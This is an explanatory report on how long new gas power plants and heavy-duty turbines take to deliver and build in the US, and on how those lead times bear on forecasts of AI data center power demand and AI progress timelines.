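# How long new nuclear, geothermal and gas power takes to build, and what that means for forecasts of AI growth

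## What a power plant's lead time measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, large buildings full of computer chips that need electricity day and night. The biggest now draw hundreds of megawatts, and companies have announced sites that would draw gigawatts, about ten times as much. Forecasts of rapid AI growth assume that those sites will get power within a few years. In the United States, where the largest build-out is happening, much of that power would have to come from plants that don't exist yet, including gas, nuclear and geothermal plants.

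A power plant's lead time is the time from a stated starting point, such as an order or a permit application, to a stated end point, such as delivery or commercial operation. Anyone who quotes a lead time has to name both points, because the same gas plant can have a lead time of one year or eight depending on which points are chosen.

### Power, energy and capacity

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant delivers electricity or a data center uses it. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, an amount of electricity. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, gives the example of a 1 MW generator, which produces 1 MWh in an hour at full output and 0.5 MWh at half output. National totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a million MWh. A data center that draws a steady 1 GW for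 a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh.

US power plants had a combined capacity of about 1,281 GW at the end of 2025 and generated about 4,429 TWh that year, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. At full output all year, they would have generated about 11,220 TWh. Their capacity factor, the ratio of actual to possible output, was therefore about 39%. Most of the other 61% was not spare supply for new customers. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and some gas plants run only for the few hours when demand peaks.

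The same conversion can check a forecast. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that over 80 GW of US data centers could come online by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running every hour of the year uses only 701 TWh. The two figures are consistent only if the capacity is above 91 GW, or if the 80 GW counts only the chips and the 800 TWh includes cooling.

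*Capacity vs. Energy*, a primer from the grid operator ISO New England, defines nameplate capacity as the manufacturer's figure for the most a generator can produce without exceeding its design limits. Firm capacity is the part of it that planners can count on when demand is highest. CSIS lists the share of nameplate capacity that PJM, the operator of the largest US grid, counts as firm for each kind of plant: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Gas is rated below nuclear because winter storms can interrupt its fuel supply. One GW of firm capacity therefore takes about 1.3 GW of gas turbines or 7.7 GW of solar panels. Other grids rate plants differently, so these ratios are only a guide elsewhere.

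Data centers also have a peak and an average power draw. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in servers of eight. Each server draws 7.3 kilowatts on average and 8.5 at most, so all the servers average about 91 MW. The site's design load is 131 MW, because its power system has to cover every server's maximum draw, cooling on the hottest days and a 5% margin.

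A data center can draw electricity from the public grid or from on-site generators that feed it directly, an arrangement the industry calls "behind the meter". A site with no grid connection is "islanded". It avoids the interconnection queue, the list of plants or large users waiting for approval to connect to the grid, but has no grid backup. Newkirk and colleagues therefore give their islanded gas plant enough diesel generators to power the whole data center, plus a spare, with at least 72 hours of fuel.

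### From site to commercial operation

The table lists the stages of a US gas plant project in the order they usually begin. Most of the durations come from *Natural Gas Generators*, a chapter in an open university textbook. A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and releases the hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam that generates more electricity, so it needs more equipment and takes longer to build.

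| Stage | What it involves | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Site and fuel | Land, water, a gas supply contract, a pipeline connection | 3–6 months for the contract; about 5 years for a new pipeline |
| Permits | Studies of soil, wildlife, stormwater and air quality, then approvals | 3–12 months |
| Financing | Loans and investment | Varies with the contracts behind them |
| Equipment order | Deposit, firm order, manufacture, delivery | About 5 years for a turbine |
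| Construction | Groundwork, installation, wiring and piping | 12–18 months simple-cycle; 18–36 combined-cycle |
| Grid connection | Application, studies, new lines and substations | Often several years; none if islanded |
| Testing | Trial runs, first power, emissions tests, handover | 2–4 months, up to 6 for complex plants |
| Commercial operation | The plant has passed its tests and supplies power under contract | End point |

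First power, the first electricity a plant delivers, normally comes during testing. A data center cannot rely on the plant at that stage because engineers are still switching the generator on and off.

Many of these stages overlap. Developers apply for permits, negotiate for gas and look for lenders in the same months that the grid operator studies the connection. Equipment orders now come especially early. *Understanding the new realities of gas project development*, by the engineering contractor Burns & McDonnell, describes owners who pay deposits as soon as the conceptual design is clear enough to approach a supplier. The firm adds that supplier delivery dates often affect the schedule more than engineering or construction does. While the factory builds the turbine, crews can prepare the site, pour foundations and put up buildings.

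Other steps have to wait. Crews cannot install a turbine before it arrives, and engineers cannot test it without fuel or, at a grid-connected plant, a live connection. Some of these waits can be avoided. For example, a plant whose pipeline is late can start on liquefied or compressed gas delivered by truck, at a higher price.

The split between development and construction time varies a good deal by technology. *Delivering the Energy Transition*, Gorgian's 2025 brief from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives a solar farm two to four years of development before one or two years of construction. Across the technologies EPRI studied, whole projects take from two or three years for batteries to more than ten for a large reactor.

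### Why quoted lead times disagree

Two statements from 2026 about gas turbine lead times seem to contradict each other. In March, Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at EPRI, wrote that large turbines "now require more than five years from order to delivery". In August, the consultancy Charles River Associates told a PJM committee that recent gas turbine projects took about 36 months "from order to operation", as S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026) reports. The consultants' figure is two years shorter, even though it also includes installing and testing the turbine.

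The difference comes mainly from when the owners ordered. A 36-month project that finished recently began with an order in about 2022 or 2023, while Noble was describing an order made in 2026. An executive at the turbine maker Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that turbine lead times had grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more. Two years for the turbine plus one to install and test it nearly matches the consultants' 36 months.

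So both figures can be right, but only Noble's describes a large turbine ordered now. The consultants use their 36 months to estimate future capacity from recent orders. That method may work well enough for small turbines, which Noble puts at 18 to 36 months from order, but for heavy-duty turbines, the large machines built for power stations, it would predict that plants come online years too early.

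A buyer often starts by paying to reserve a slot in the factory's schedule and signs a firm order later. Siemens Energy aims to convert reservations into orders within six to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global. Counting from the reservation therefore gives a longer lead time than counting from the order, even for the same machine. Makers also differ in their backlogs, the equipment that customers have ordered or reserved but not yet received. Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, gives lead times of three years or more at Siemens Energy, while Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that in July GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 deliveries.

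Some sources give both kinds of figure in one paragraph. CSIS wrote in 2025 that building a gas plant "can take as little as a year", but that a project ordering equipment at that time was unlikely to be running before 2030. The one year covers the work on the site, and the rest of the time is spent waiting for the turbine.

### The schedule arithmetic

Newkirk and colleagues set out their gas-plant schedule plainly enough for a reader to recompute it. They use "construction" in a wide sense that takes in permitting, design, building, testing and commissioning, and they allow 40 months for a simple-cycle plant. Turbine delivery takes 36 months. They estimate that 30% of the 40 months' work, or 12 months, has to wait for the turbine, while the other 28 months' work goes on in parallel. Hence:

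36 months for delivery + 12 months of work that needs the turbine = 48 months.

A combined-cycle plant, with 42 months of work, would take 48.6 months. In general, a project takes the larger of B and D + 0.3 × B, where D is the delivery time and B is the full length of the build.

Two of these assumptions may be optimistic. Newkirk and colleagues use 36 months for every turbine model, but that is the fastest delivery any manufacturer reported. They also assume that the owner starts permitting and orders the turbine on the same day, so an owner who orders a year after starting permitting has to add a year to the total.

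Suppose an owner orders a turbine in December 2026 and receives it 50 months later, in February 2031, a plausible date given GE Vernova's reservations. Adding the same 12 months brings the total to 62, and the plant enters commercial operation in February 2032. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* compares plants that enter service in 2031, which the agency treats as the first year when every technology in the comparison could be running. This gas plant would miss that year. The 62 months also don't allow for slip, which is how far a project's target date moves after its first announcement. Fulleman and Moglen, also of EPRI, find that year-long delays are common in the historical record, and one such delay would push the plant into 2033.

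A plant's lead time depends as much on how much of the work overlaps as on the turbine's delivery date. If the owner did nothing until the turbine arrived and then started on permits, the same plant would take 50 + 40 = 90 months and open in mid-2034. *Natural Gas Generators* gives a range of six to ten years for gas projects, from concept to operation. That range makes sense for owners who do most steps one after another or need a new pipeline, but it is too long for an owner who has a site with gas and starts everything at once.

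In these sums, as in any project schedule, the longest chain of dependent steps sets the finish date, and shortening a step outside that chain doesn't bring the date forward. Schedulers call this chain the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office, defines it as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities, and uses "float" for the time a step can run late without delaying the finish.

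In the 2032 example, the work that can go ahead without the turbine takes 28 months and must be finished within 50, so it has 22 months of float. The owner could begin permitting as late as October 2028 and still open on time. A reform that cut six months from permitting would therefore not change the February 2032 opening date. Installing and testing the turbine in nine months instead of 12 would let the plant open three months earlier. If the turbine arrived a year early, the plant could open a year earlier, provided no other chain of work delayed it.

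In the original 48-month schedule, faster turbine delivery shortens the total only until delivery takes 28 months. After that, the 40-month build is the longest chain, and speeding up delivery further doesn't help. Newkirk and colleagues also test an optimistic case in which a gas plant is running after 36 months, and they suggest that either overlapping the work better or getting the turbine much earlier could achieve it. By their own formula, neither is enough, because the total cannot fall below 40 months unless the build itself gets shorter.

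GAO's *Best Practice 6* advises managers to watch near-critical paths because a chain that is almost the longest can easily become the longest. Gas supply is one such path. A new pipeline takes about 60 months, and the plant then needs two to four months of testing with the gas, for a total of 62 to 64 months, compared with 62 for the turbine chain in the 2032 example. At a site without a pipeline, an owner who paid extra to get a turbine in 2030 would probably gain nothing unless trucks could bring enough fuel until the pipeline was finished.

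Removing a step from the longest chain of steps can shorten a project more than speeding that step up. Gorgian estimates that solar projects take three to six years in total, and that grid connection and permitting are the two factors most likely to determine how long they take. Newkirk and colleagues allow 24 months for solar panels and batteries that supply a data center directly, without a grid connection.

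## How much power AI growth forecasts need, and by when

A gas plant that opens in 2032 is years too late for some AI forecasts and early enough for others, depending on how many gigawatts each forecast requires and by when. Most AI forecasts give a date, but many express growth as computing power, measured in chips or arithmetic operations, which the reader has to convert to gigawatts.

### From computing power to gigawatts

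The power a data center needs is the number of chips, times the watts each chip draws with its share of the server, times an allowance for cooling and other building equipment. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI and the AI research group Epoch AI, the rest of the server typically roughly doubles the draw of the chips alone, and the building adds another 10–30%.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, planned to install 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a campus in Abilene, Texas. One Blackwell chip, the B200, is rated at 1,000 watts and draws close to 2,000 with its share of the server. At 2,000 watts each, 400,000 chips would need about 800 MW of IT power, which is the power for computing hardware alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene's IT power at about 824 MW in November 2026. Epoch AI normally estimates the power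 of a whole facility by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else. Multiplying 800 MW by 1.4 gives 1,120 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that OpenAI had planned.

Forecasts of the power needed for training, the process that produces an AI model, start with the number of operations. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 3, probably over about 120 days. An Nvidia H100 chip can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but training runs typically achieve only 30–40% of that speed. At 40%, one chip performs about 4.1 × 10²¹ operations in 120 days, so the run would need about 96,000 chips. EPRI allows 1,500 watts of data center capacity for each H100, so the run would need about 145 MW. xAI actually used at least 100,000 H100s, in a data center with a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

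The 40% in that sum describes how fast the chips work. Annual energy use depends on the average power draw, for which EPRI uses 70% of capacity. At that rate, a 1 GW data center uses 6.1 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh at full capacity.

Estimates of the power needed per H100 differ, even though the chip has been on sale for four years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, allows 1,000 watts per H100, including data center overhead. The model site of Newkirk and colleagues needs 1,310 watts per chip, and EPRI's figure is 50% higher than Dean's. Two forecasts could therefore assume that companies will install the same number of chips and still differ by 50% on the power needed.

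Newer chips do more work per watt. EPRI finds that the efficiency of AI chips has improved by 26–40% a year. Training runs have also become longer, which spreads the same energy over more days and lowers the peak. Growth in power is growth in computing power divided by both of these. If computing power quadruples each year, runs lengthen by 26% and efficiency improves by 40%:

4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40) = 2.27 times a year.

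Since 2018 the actual growth in power for the largest runs has been about 2.2 times a year.

EPRI and Epoch AI expect the power drawn by the largest AI training runs to grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year to 2030. These runs drew 100–150 MW in 2025, and the forecast is 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, though EPRI considers the top of that range less achievable. Most of these growth rates would be faster than before, because runs can't keep getting longer. Many already last about 100 days, and a run that started later with better chips and methods would outperform one lasting more than 14 or 15 months.

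Efficiency gains don't guarantee lower power demand, since a company that gets more computing from each watt may buy more chips. Computing per dollar has been improving at about the same rate as computing per watt, so the chips that a billion dollars buys use roughly the same number of megawatts each year. EPRI estimates that $371 billion, one projection of AI investment in 2025, pays for about 5 million B200 chips, or 10 GW of power demand. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports that a much more efficient server would have to be adopted very quickly to change power demand much before 2028.

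### The main demand forecasts

EPRI and Epoch AI also forecast the total power that AI data centers in the United States will need. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) summarizes a newer forecast for all US data centers. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, covers the whole world. *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), from the US research institute RAND, covers AI data centers worldwide, but it is nearly two years old and is included only as history. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, also covers AI data centers worldwide.

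| Forecast | Published | What it covers | Method | Figures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | US AI capacity | Trends in chips and investment | 5 GW in 2025, over 50 GW by 2030 | 58% |
| EPRI | February 2026 | Electricity for all US data centers | Share of planned projects that open | 177–192 TWh in 2024, 380–790 TWh in 2030 | 12–28% |
| IEA | 2026 | Electricity for all data centers worldwide | Central projection, with bottlenecks | 485 TWh in 2025, 950 TWh in 2030 | 14% |
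| RAND | February 2025 | World AI capacity | Growth in chip supply | 68 GW by 2027, 327 GW by 2030 | 69% |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | World AI capacity | Limits on chip production | 30 GW at the start of 2026, about 370 GW by 2031 | 52–65% |

Growing from 5 to 50 GW in five years is a tenfold increase, or 58% a year, because the fifth root of ten is 1.58.

EPRI and Epoch AI drew their 50 GW figure from several methods. Extending the trend in installed chips gives 60 GW in the US by 2030, and an aggressive expansion of chip production gives 70 GW. Investment growth of 40% a year gives 50 GW, and growth of only 5% gives 30 GW. The 5% case needs little more than 2025's spending repeated every year, but spending has grown much faster than that. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026, to about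 $700 billion. At EPRI's ratio, that would pay for about 19 GW worldwide if the companies spent all of it on AI.

All of these routes assume that the US has half the world's AI capacity. EPRI's own evidence suggests a higher share, since the US had 75% of the computing performance in one dataset of large AI clusters. With a 70% share, 70 GW of a 100 GW world total would be in the US.

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) bases its forecast on building projects instead of chips. In the low scenario, most of the projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030. In the high scenario, all the projects in both groups are running, plus 30% of those in early planning. Data centers would then use between 9% and 17% of US electricity, up from 4–5% today. This range is 60% above EPRI's previous one. It equals an average of 43–90 GW over the year,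 compared with about 21 GW in 2024. The extra 45 GW of AI capacity in the 2025 forecast would draw about 32 GW on average at 70% use, so it fits in the lower half of EPRI's newer range.

The IEA's 950 TWh is an average of 108 GW (950,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours), about twice the 2025 figure. The agency expects electricity use at AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025. To explain the slowdown, it points to tight supplies of energy equipment and chips, including a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that it expects to last at least through 2027.

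RAND's forecast has so far proved low, if anything. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives RAND's figure for 2025 as about 21 GW. Europe 2031 estimates that actual AI capacity was about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Growing from there to RAND's 68 GW by the end of 2027 would take about 50% a year. However, the comparison with actual capacity tests only the forecast's first year, and reaching RAND's 327 GW would take sustained growth of about 60% a year until the end of 2030.

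The check also shows how much depends on the starting figure. EPRI starts from 10 GW worldwide in 2025. Growth of 70% a year would turn that into 142 GW after five years, but would turn RAND's 21 GW into 298 GW. If the world had 30 GW at the start of 2026, the US probably had 15 to 21 GW, and reaching 50 GW by the end of 2030 would take only 19–27% growth a year, about the pace the IEA expects for AI worldwide. These estimates can't all measure the same thing, because capacity that tripled in a year doesn't fit with electricity use that rose by half. Still, the 58% annual growth rate isn't enough reason to dismiss 50 GW, because the required rate would be lower from a higher starting figure.

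Europe 2031 forecasts that the US will account for a little under 70% of the 370 GW in 2031, or about 255 GW. That is five times EPRI's figure for 2030 and a fifth of the capacity of all US power plants today.

### Forecasts that assume power and forecasts that limit it

Three forecasts of AI's power needs assume that electricity will be available whenever the chips are. EPRI and Epoch AI say that their 2025 forecast leaves out limits on power supply and that it is unclear whether the demand can be met. RAND's researchers extrapolated chip supply, though RAND has since examined the obstacles to new US capacity in *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026). Europe 2031's forecast is limited mainly by the machines that print the most advanced chips.

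Dean also sees the limits in chip factories. He expects 50 GW of US AI data centers by the end of 2027 and compares this with a national capacity of 1,350 GW. That share, about 3.5%, understates the difficulty because little of the capacity is spare. He expects total US capacity to rise by only 70 GW, from 1,280 GW to 1,350 GW. If all 70 GW were solar, PJM would count about 9 GW of it as firm.

Other forecasts include limits on growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* tests four possible constraints on training: power, chip production, data and the delays in moving data between chips. It concludes that training could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030, though the constraints might take hold soon after. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* included energy bottlenecks among the uncertainties in its 2025 scenarios, and the IEA now considers very rapid near-term growth less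 likely because of them. DNV (2026), an energy consultancy, expects AI's power demand to shift from exponential growth to a steep but more linear rise.

EPRI's 2026 scenarios fall somewhere in between. Their completion shares reflect every reason a project might not open by 2030, including a lack of power, lost financing or a lost building permit, so we can't tell from them how much more would get built if only power became easier to find.

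Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) is the forecast that deals most directly with construction time. It argues that investors want to see returns from each step up in scale before paying for the next, and that bigger steps take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time, so a trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on current trends might not arrive until about 2035.

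Epoch AI allows two to three years for a very large power plant in that calculation. Large US plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI chose the low end because it expected AI demand to remove some of the obstacles. A gas plant whose owner orders a heavy-duty turbine now would take about five years. An AI company investing $10–30 billion would then wait as long as Epoch AI expects only for a $300 billion investment, which would require entirely new chip factories. Five years would overstate the delay for a data center that can use spare grid capacity or smaller generators, but Epoch AI's forecast, though cautious, is optimistic for one that needs a new large plant.

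### What AI timeline forecasts assume

Dean's supplement to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast of when AI will reach certain levels of ability, estimates the power AI would need. AI data centers would draw 29 GW worldwide by the end of 2026. In 2027, companies would add 60 million H100-equivalents, meaning chips that do the same work as 60 million H100s. At 550 watts per H100-equivalent, these would draw 33 GW, bringing the total to 62 GW. The leading company alone would use 10 GW.

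The AI Futures Project's later forecasts come from a model that sets each milestone at a certain level of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). A power shortage could delay a milestone in this model only by slowing the growth of computing power. The AI Futures Project does expect slower growth, and wrote in a reply to a reader that growth in computing power and research staff slows the further out the model projects. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected slower growth in training compute to push dates back.

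The group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, moved the dates the other way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, from which they calculate that AI is already speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They make the 2027 date conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown" but attach no condition about electricity, and most of their methods extrapolate how much AI speeds up research.

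A forecast for 2027 can reasonably leave out new power plants. An AI system that arrives that year will run in data centers that already exist or are now under construction, and no heavy-duty turbine ordered today could reach them in time. A delay to power that companies have already arranged could still hold the system back.

Power plants matter more to forecasts for 2030 and after. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projects that growth in computing power will start to slow after about four years, around 2029. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a way to estimate how a slowdown would affect AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If computing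 power doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight.

This applies less if AI can improve itself without more chips. In one of their methods, Lifland and colleagues assume that it can, through better software alone. Epoch AI's argument about lead times suggests otherwise, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. In Dean's projection, the leading company uses 35% of its computing power for experiments, more than for training runs. So a power shortage would probably slow progress even if most of it comes from better software, though by less than the model of time horizons implies.

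### Company plans and actual demand

The largest AI campus in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that its IT equipment draws about 1,037 MW, or about 1,240 MW with cooling and other overhead. In September 2024 the largest was xAI's Colossus, at about 150 MW. The power of the largest campus therefore grew about 2.6 times a year, the same rate as in EPRI and Epoch AI's central forecast for training runs. The computing capacity of the largest site has grown faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI.

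Epoch AI's five largest planned campuses are all in the US. The facility figures below apply its standard overheads of 1.2 and 1.4.

| Campus | Planned IT power | Approximate facility power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2.7 GW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2.3 GW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2.5 GW | 2028 |
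| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2.0 GW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2.1 GW | 2027 |

Together they would need about 11.6 GW, less than a quarter of the 50 GW forecast for 2030. Epoch AI includes a planned site only when construction has started and completion looks likely, but its figures are still estimates. Its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

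Companies say they want to build much more than this list shows. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate program has about 7 GW of planned capacity and a target of 10 GW. Meta has said that Hyperion, in Louisiana, could grow to 5 GW. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that training a frontier model would take a 5 GW network of data centers by 2027, but did not present a plan to build one. No single campus in the table comes near that, so a company would have to link several. Google has already trained models across data centers in different metropolitan areas, which spreads the load over more than one local grid. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 GW of gigawatt-scale announcements in six countries outside the US, China and Europe, including 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates.

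Companies can announce projects at little cost and later change their plans. Huq (2025), writing for S&P Global, noted that EPRI's list of large projects still included a 5 GW Stargate site that might already have been canceled. Projects under construction can also fall behind schedule. In January 2026, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported Epoch AI's projection that Meta's Prometheus campus would exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026. In early November, Prometheus was not among Epoch AI's top three, so its IT power was below Abilene's 824 MW and its total facility power was at most about 990 MW.

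Adding up every request that developers make to utilities would overstate how much power data centers need and how soon they need it. Some requests come from what GlobeSt calls "phantom data centers", projects whose developers ask for power without firm plans to build. Serious developers also often oversize their grid connections and then fill the buildings with servers gradually, according to the IEA. EPRI warns against treating announced megawatts as a forecast of peak demand, because new data centers take several years to ramp up and their actual peak is typically well below the stated maximum.

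Requests to utilities can also miss demand, because a data center that runs entirely on on-site power may never make one. It still needs turbines from the same factories as other buyers. EPRI's 2026 scenarios include such sites because they count electricity use regardless of where the power is generated. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), which compiles utility forecasts, warns that growth to 2030 could be lower or higher than utilities expect, and that this uncertainty makes it harder to finance equipment factories.

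## Large gas plants and the wait for turbines

A developer who orders a heavy-duty gas turbine in December 2026 will probably not get electricity from it until the early 2030s. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi in Japan make most of these machines. All three are raising output, but they have already sold most of what they can build in the next few years. Data center developers also compete with utilities worldwide. GE Vernova alone has about 100 gas turbine customers in 26 countries.

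### How a heavy-duty turbine is made

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a shaft connected to a generator. The exhaust reaching the first rows is hotter than the melting point of the metal in the blades. Cooler air flowing through channels inside the blades and a ceramic layer on the outside, called the thermal barrier coating, keep the blades from melting.

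Making such a blade is slow. Workers mold wax around a ceramic core that has the shape of the cooling channels, build a ceramic shell around the wax and melt the wax out. They pour a nickel alloy into the gap and let it solidify gradually from one end, so that the metal forms either crystals that line up along the blade or a single crystal. Then they dissolve the core, machine the blade and apply the coating. A small flaw in the metal or the coating can shorten the blade's life and may stay hidden until the turbine has run for thousands of hours.

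Few suppliers can do this work, and Noble, of EPRI, warns that bringing in new ones too quickly could cause problems years later with the quality and life of the parts. The industry also needs more factory space, assembly capacity and skilled workers, he writes, but turbine technology doesn't seem to be holding it back.

GE Vernova has to start preparing for each increase in gas turbine output well in advance. On its July earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) said it had installed 325 new machines in its gas turbine factories and would have about 400 by the end of the year. It began hiring workers for its plant in Greenville, South Carolina, about a year before it needed them, and they trained alongside experienced staff. For its next increase, in 2028, the company expects the castings and forgings (large metal parts) to arrive in 2027.

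Until mid-2026 GE Vernova produced about 3 GW of gas turbines a quarter. It planned to raise this to 5 GW a quarter, or 20 GW a year, from July, then to 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. In its July press release (GE Vernova, 2026), the company said it was "on track" for 20 GW and 24 GW, but only that it was "implementing actions" to reach 30 GW.

The makers also remember the last boom. Around 2000, Noble writes, turbine demand was concentrated in one sector, and its collapse left the industry with excess capacity. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) adds that makers had more capacity than they could use for much of the past decade. Worldwide demand averaged only 30 GW a year in the ten years before the pandemic, according to a Mitsubishi Power executive in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security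 demand* (2026). It is now above 100 GW. If makers built enough factories for today's orders and demand then fell back to 30 GW a year, they would have more than three times the capacity they needed.

### Who is in the queue

Buyers worldwide ordered 399 turbines with a total capacity of 58.2 GW in 2024, and 846 turbines with 100.3 GW in 2025, according to EPRI. The number of turbines more than doubled, but capacity rose by 72% because the average turbine was smaller. The largest and most efficient models, known as H-class and J-class, made up 14% of the turbines ordered in 2025 but more than half of the capacity, averaging more than 400 MW each. US buyers ordered 427 of the 2025 turbines, with a capacity of 43.1 GW.

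The makers' own backlogs look like this:

| Maker | Backlog, mid-2026 | Output | Delivery for new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of slot reservations | 20 GW a year from July 2026 | Mostly 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of firm orders | 15–16 GW in 2026 | Three years or more |
| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW | Plans to double the 2024 level | 2031–34 |

*Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives the backlog figures for Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, including both numbers for Mitsubishi.

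Siemens Energy has more firm gas turbine orders than GE Vernova, but probably a smaller total once reservations are included. GE Vernova's widely quoted 116 GW includes reservations, while Siemens Energy's 69 GW covers only firm orders. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) put Siemens Energy's order backlog at about 60 GW at the end of March. In the next three months the company booked 15 GW of new orders and shipped 6 GW, which brought the backlog to about 69 GW. It expected orders and reservations together to reach 90–100 GW by the end of September.

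A slot reservation is a weaker commitment than an order. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said on the July call that the company does not book an order until the customer has a firm plan for meeting its schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that customers converted 10 GW of reservations into orders between April and June. At that rate, converting the remaining 63 GW would take more than a year and a half.

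It is harder to tell how much of the queue is for AI. About 20% of GE Vernova's 116 GW, or 23 GW worldwide, is for data centers. The share of new business seems to be much higher at Siemens Energy, where a regional sales executive said in April that data center developers placed the bulk of new turbine orders (Womack 2026, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*). She was speaking at a US conference and may have meant mainly US customers. But on a company call in June, Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said that demand was well spread across regions and types of customer, S&P Global reports.

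GE Vernova's 20% is probably too low a measure of AI's role, because a utility that buys a turbine for a data center about to join its grid would presumably count as a traditional customer. Noble says the purpose of an order isn't always clear, and some buyers are only planning for contingencies. For this reason, EPRI doesn't estimate how far turbine supply falls short of what the US needs.

Data centers may also be delaying other buyers' turbine purchases. According to Jaffe, Siemens Energy's chief executive said so much capacity had gone to data centers and the US that many other customers had put off their decisions. S&P Global reports that customers are willing to pay extra for faster delivery, especially for data centers. Paying more can put an AI company ahead of buyers who haven't yet signed, but it doesn't increase the number of turbines factories produce.

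### When the queue clears

GE Vernova publishes enough data to estimate when it will have shipped all the turbines it had sold by the end of June 2026. The company expects to produce 20 GW of turbines a year through 2027. The 2029 figure below is the midpoint between its plans for 2028 and 2030.

| Period | Output | Left of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2026 | 10 GW | 106 GW |
| 2027 | 20 GW | 86 GW |
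| 2028 | 24 GW | 62 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 35 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 5 GW |

At 30 GW a year, the last 5 GW takes two months, so the queue clears at the end of February 2031. This fits GE Vernova's statement in July that it had signed agreements into 2031.

The date the queue clears depends a good deal on how much output grows. If output stayed at 20 GW a year, the queue would last until April 2032. If it reached 24 GW in 2028 and stayed there, the queue would last until about the end of July 2031. The date also depends on how many reservations become orders. If customers gave up a quarter of their reservations, the queue would clear in August 2030. The firm orders alone would be filled by the end of 2028.

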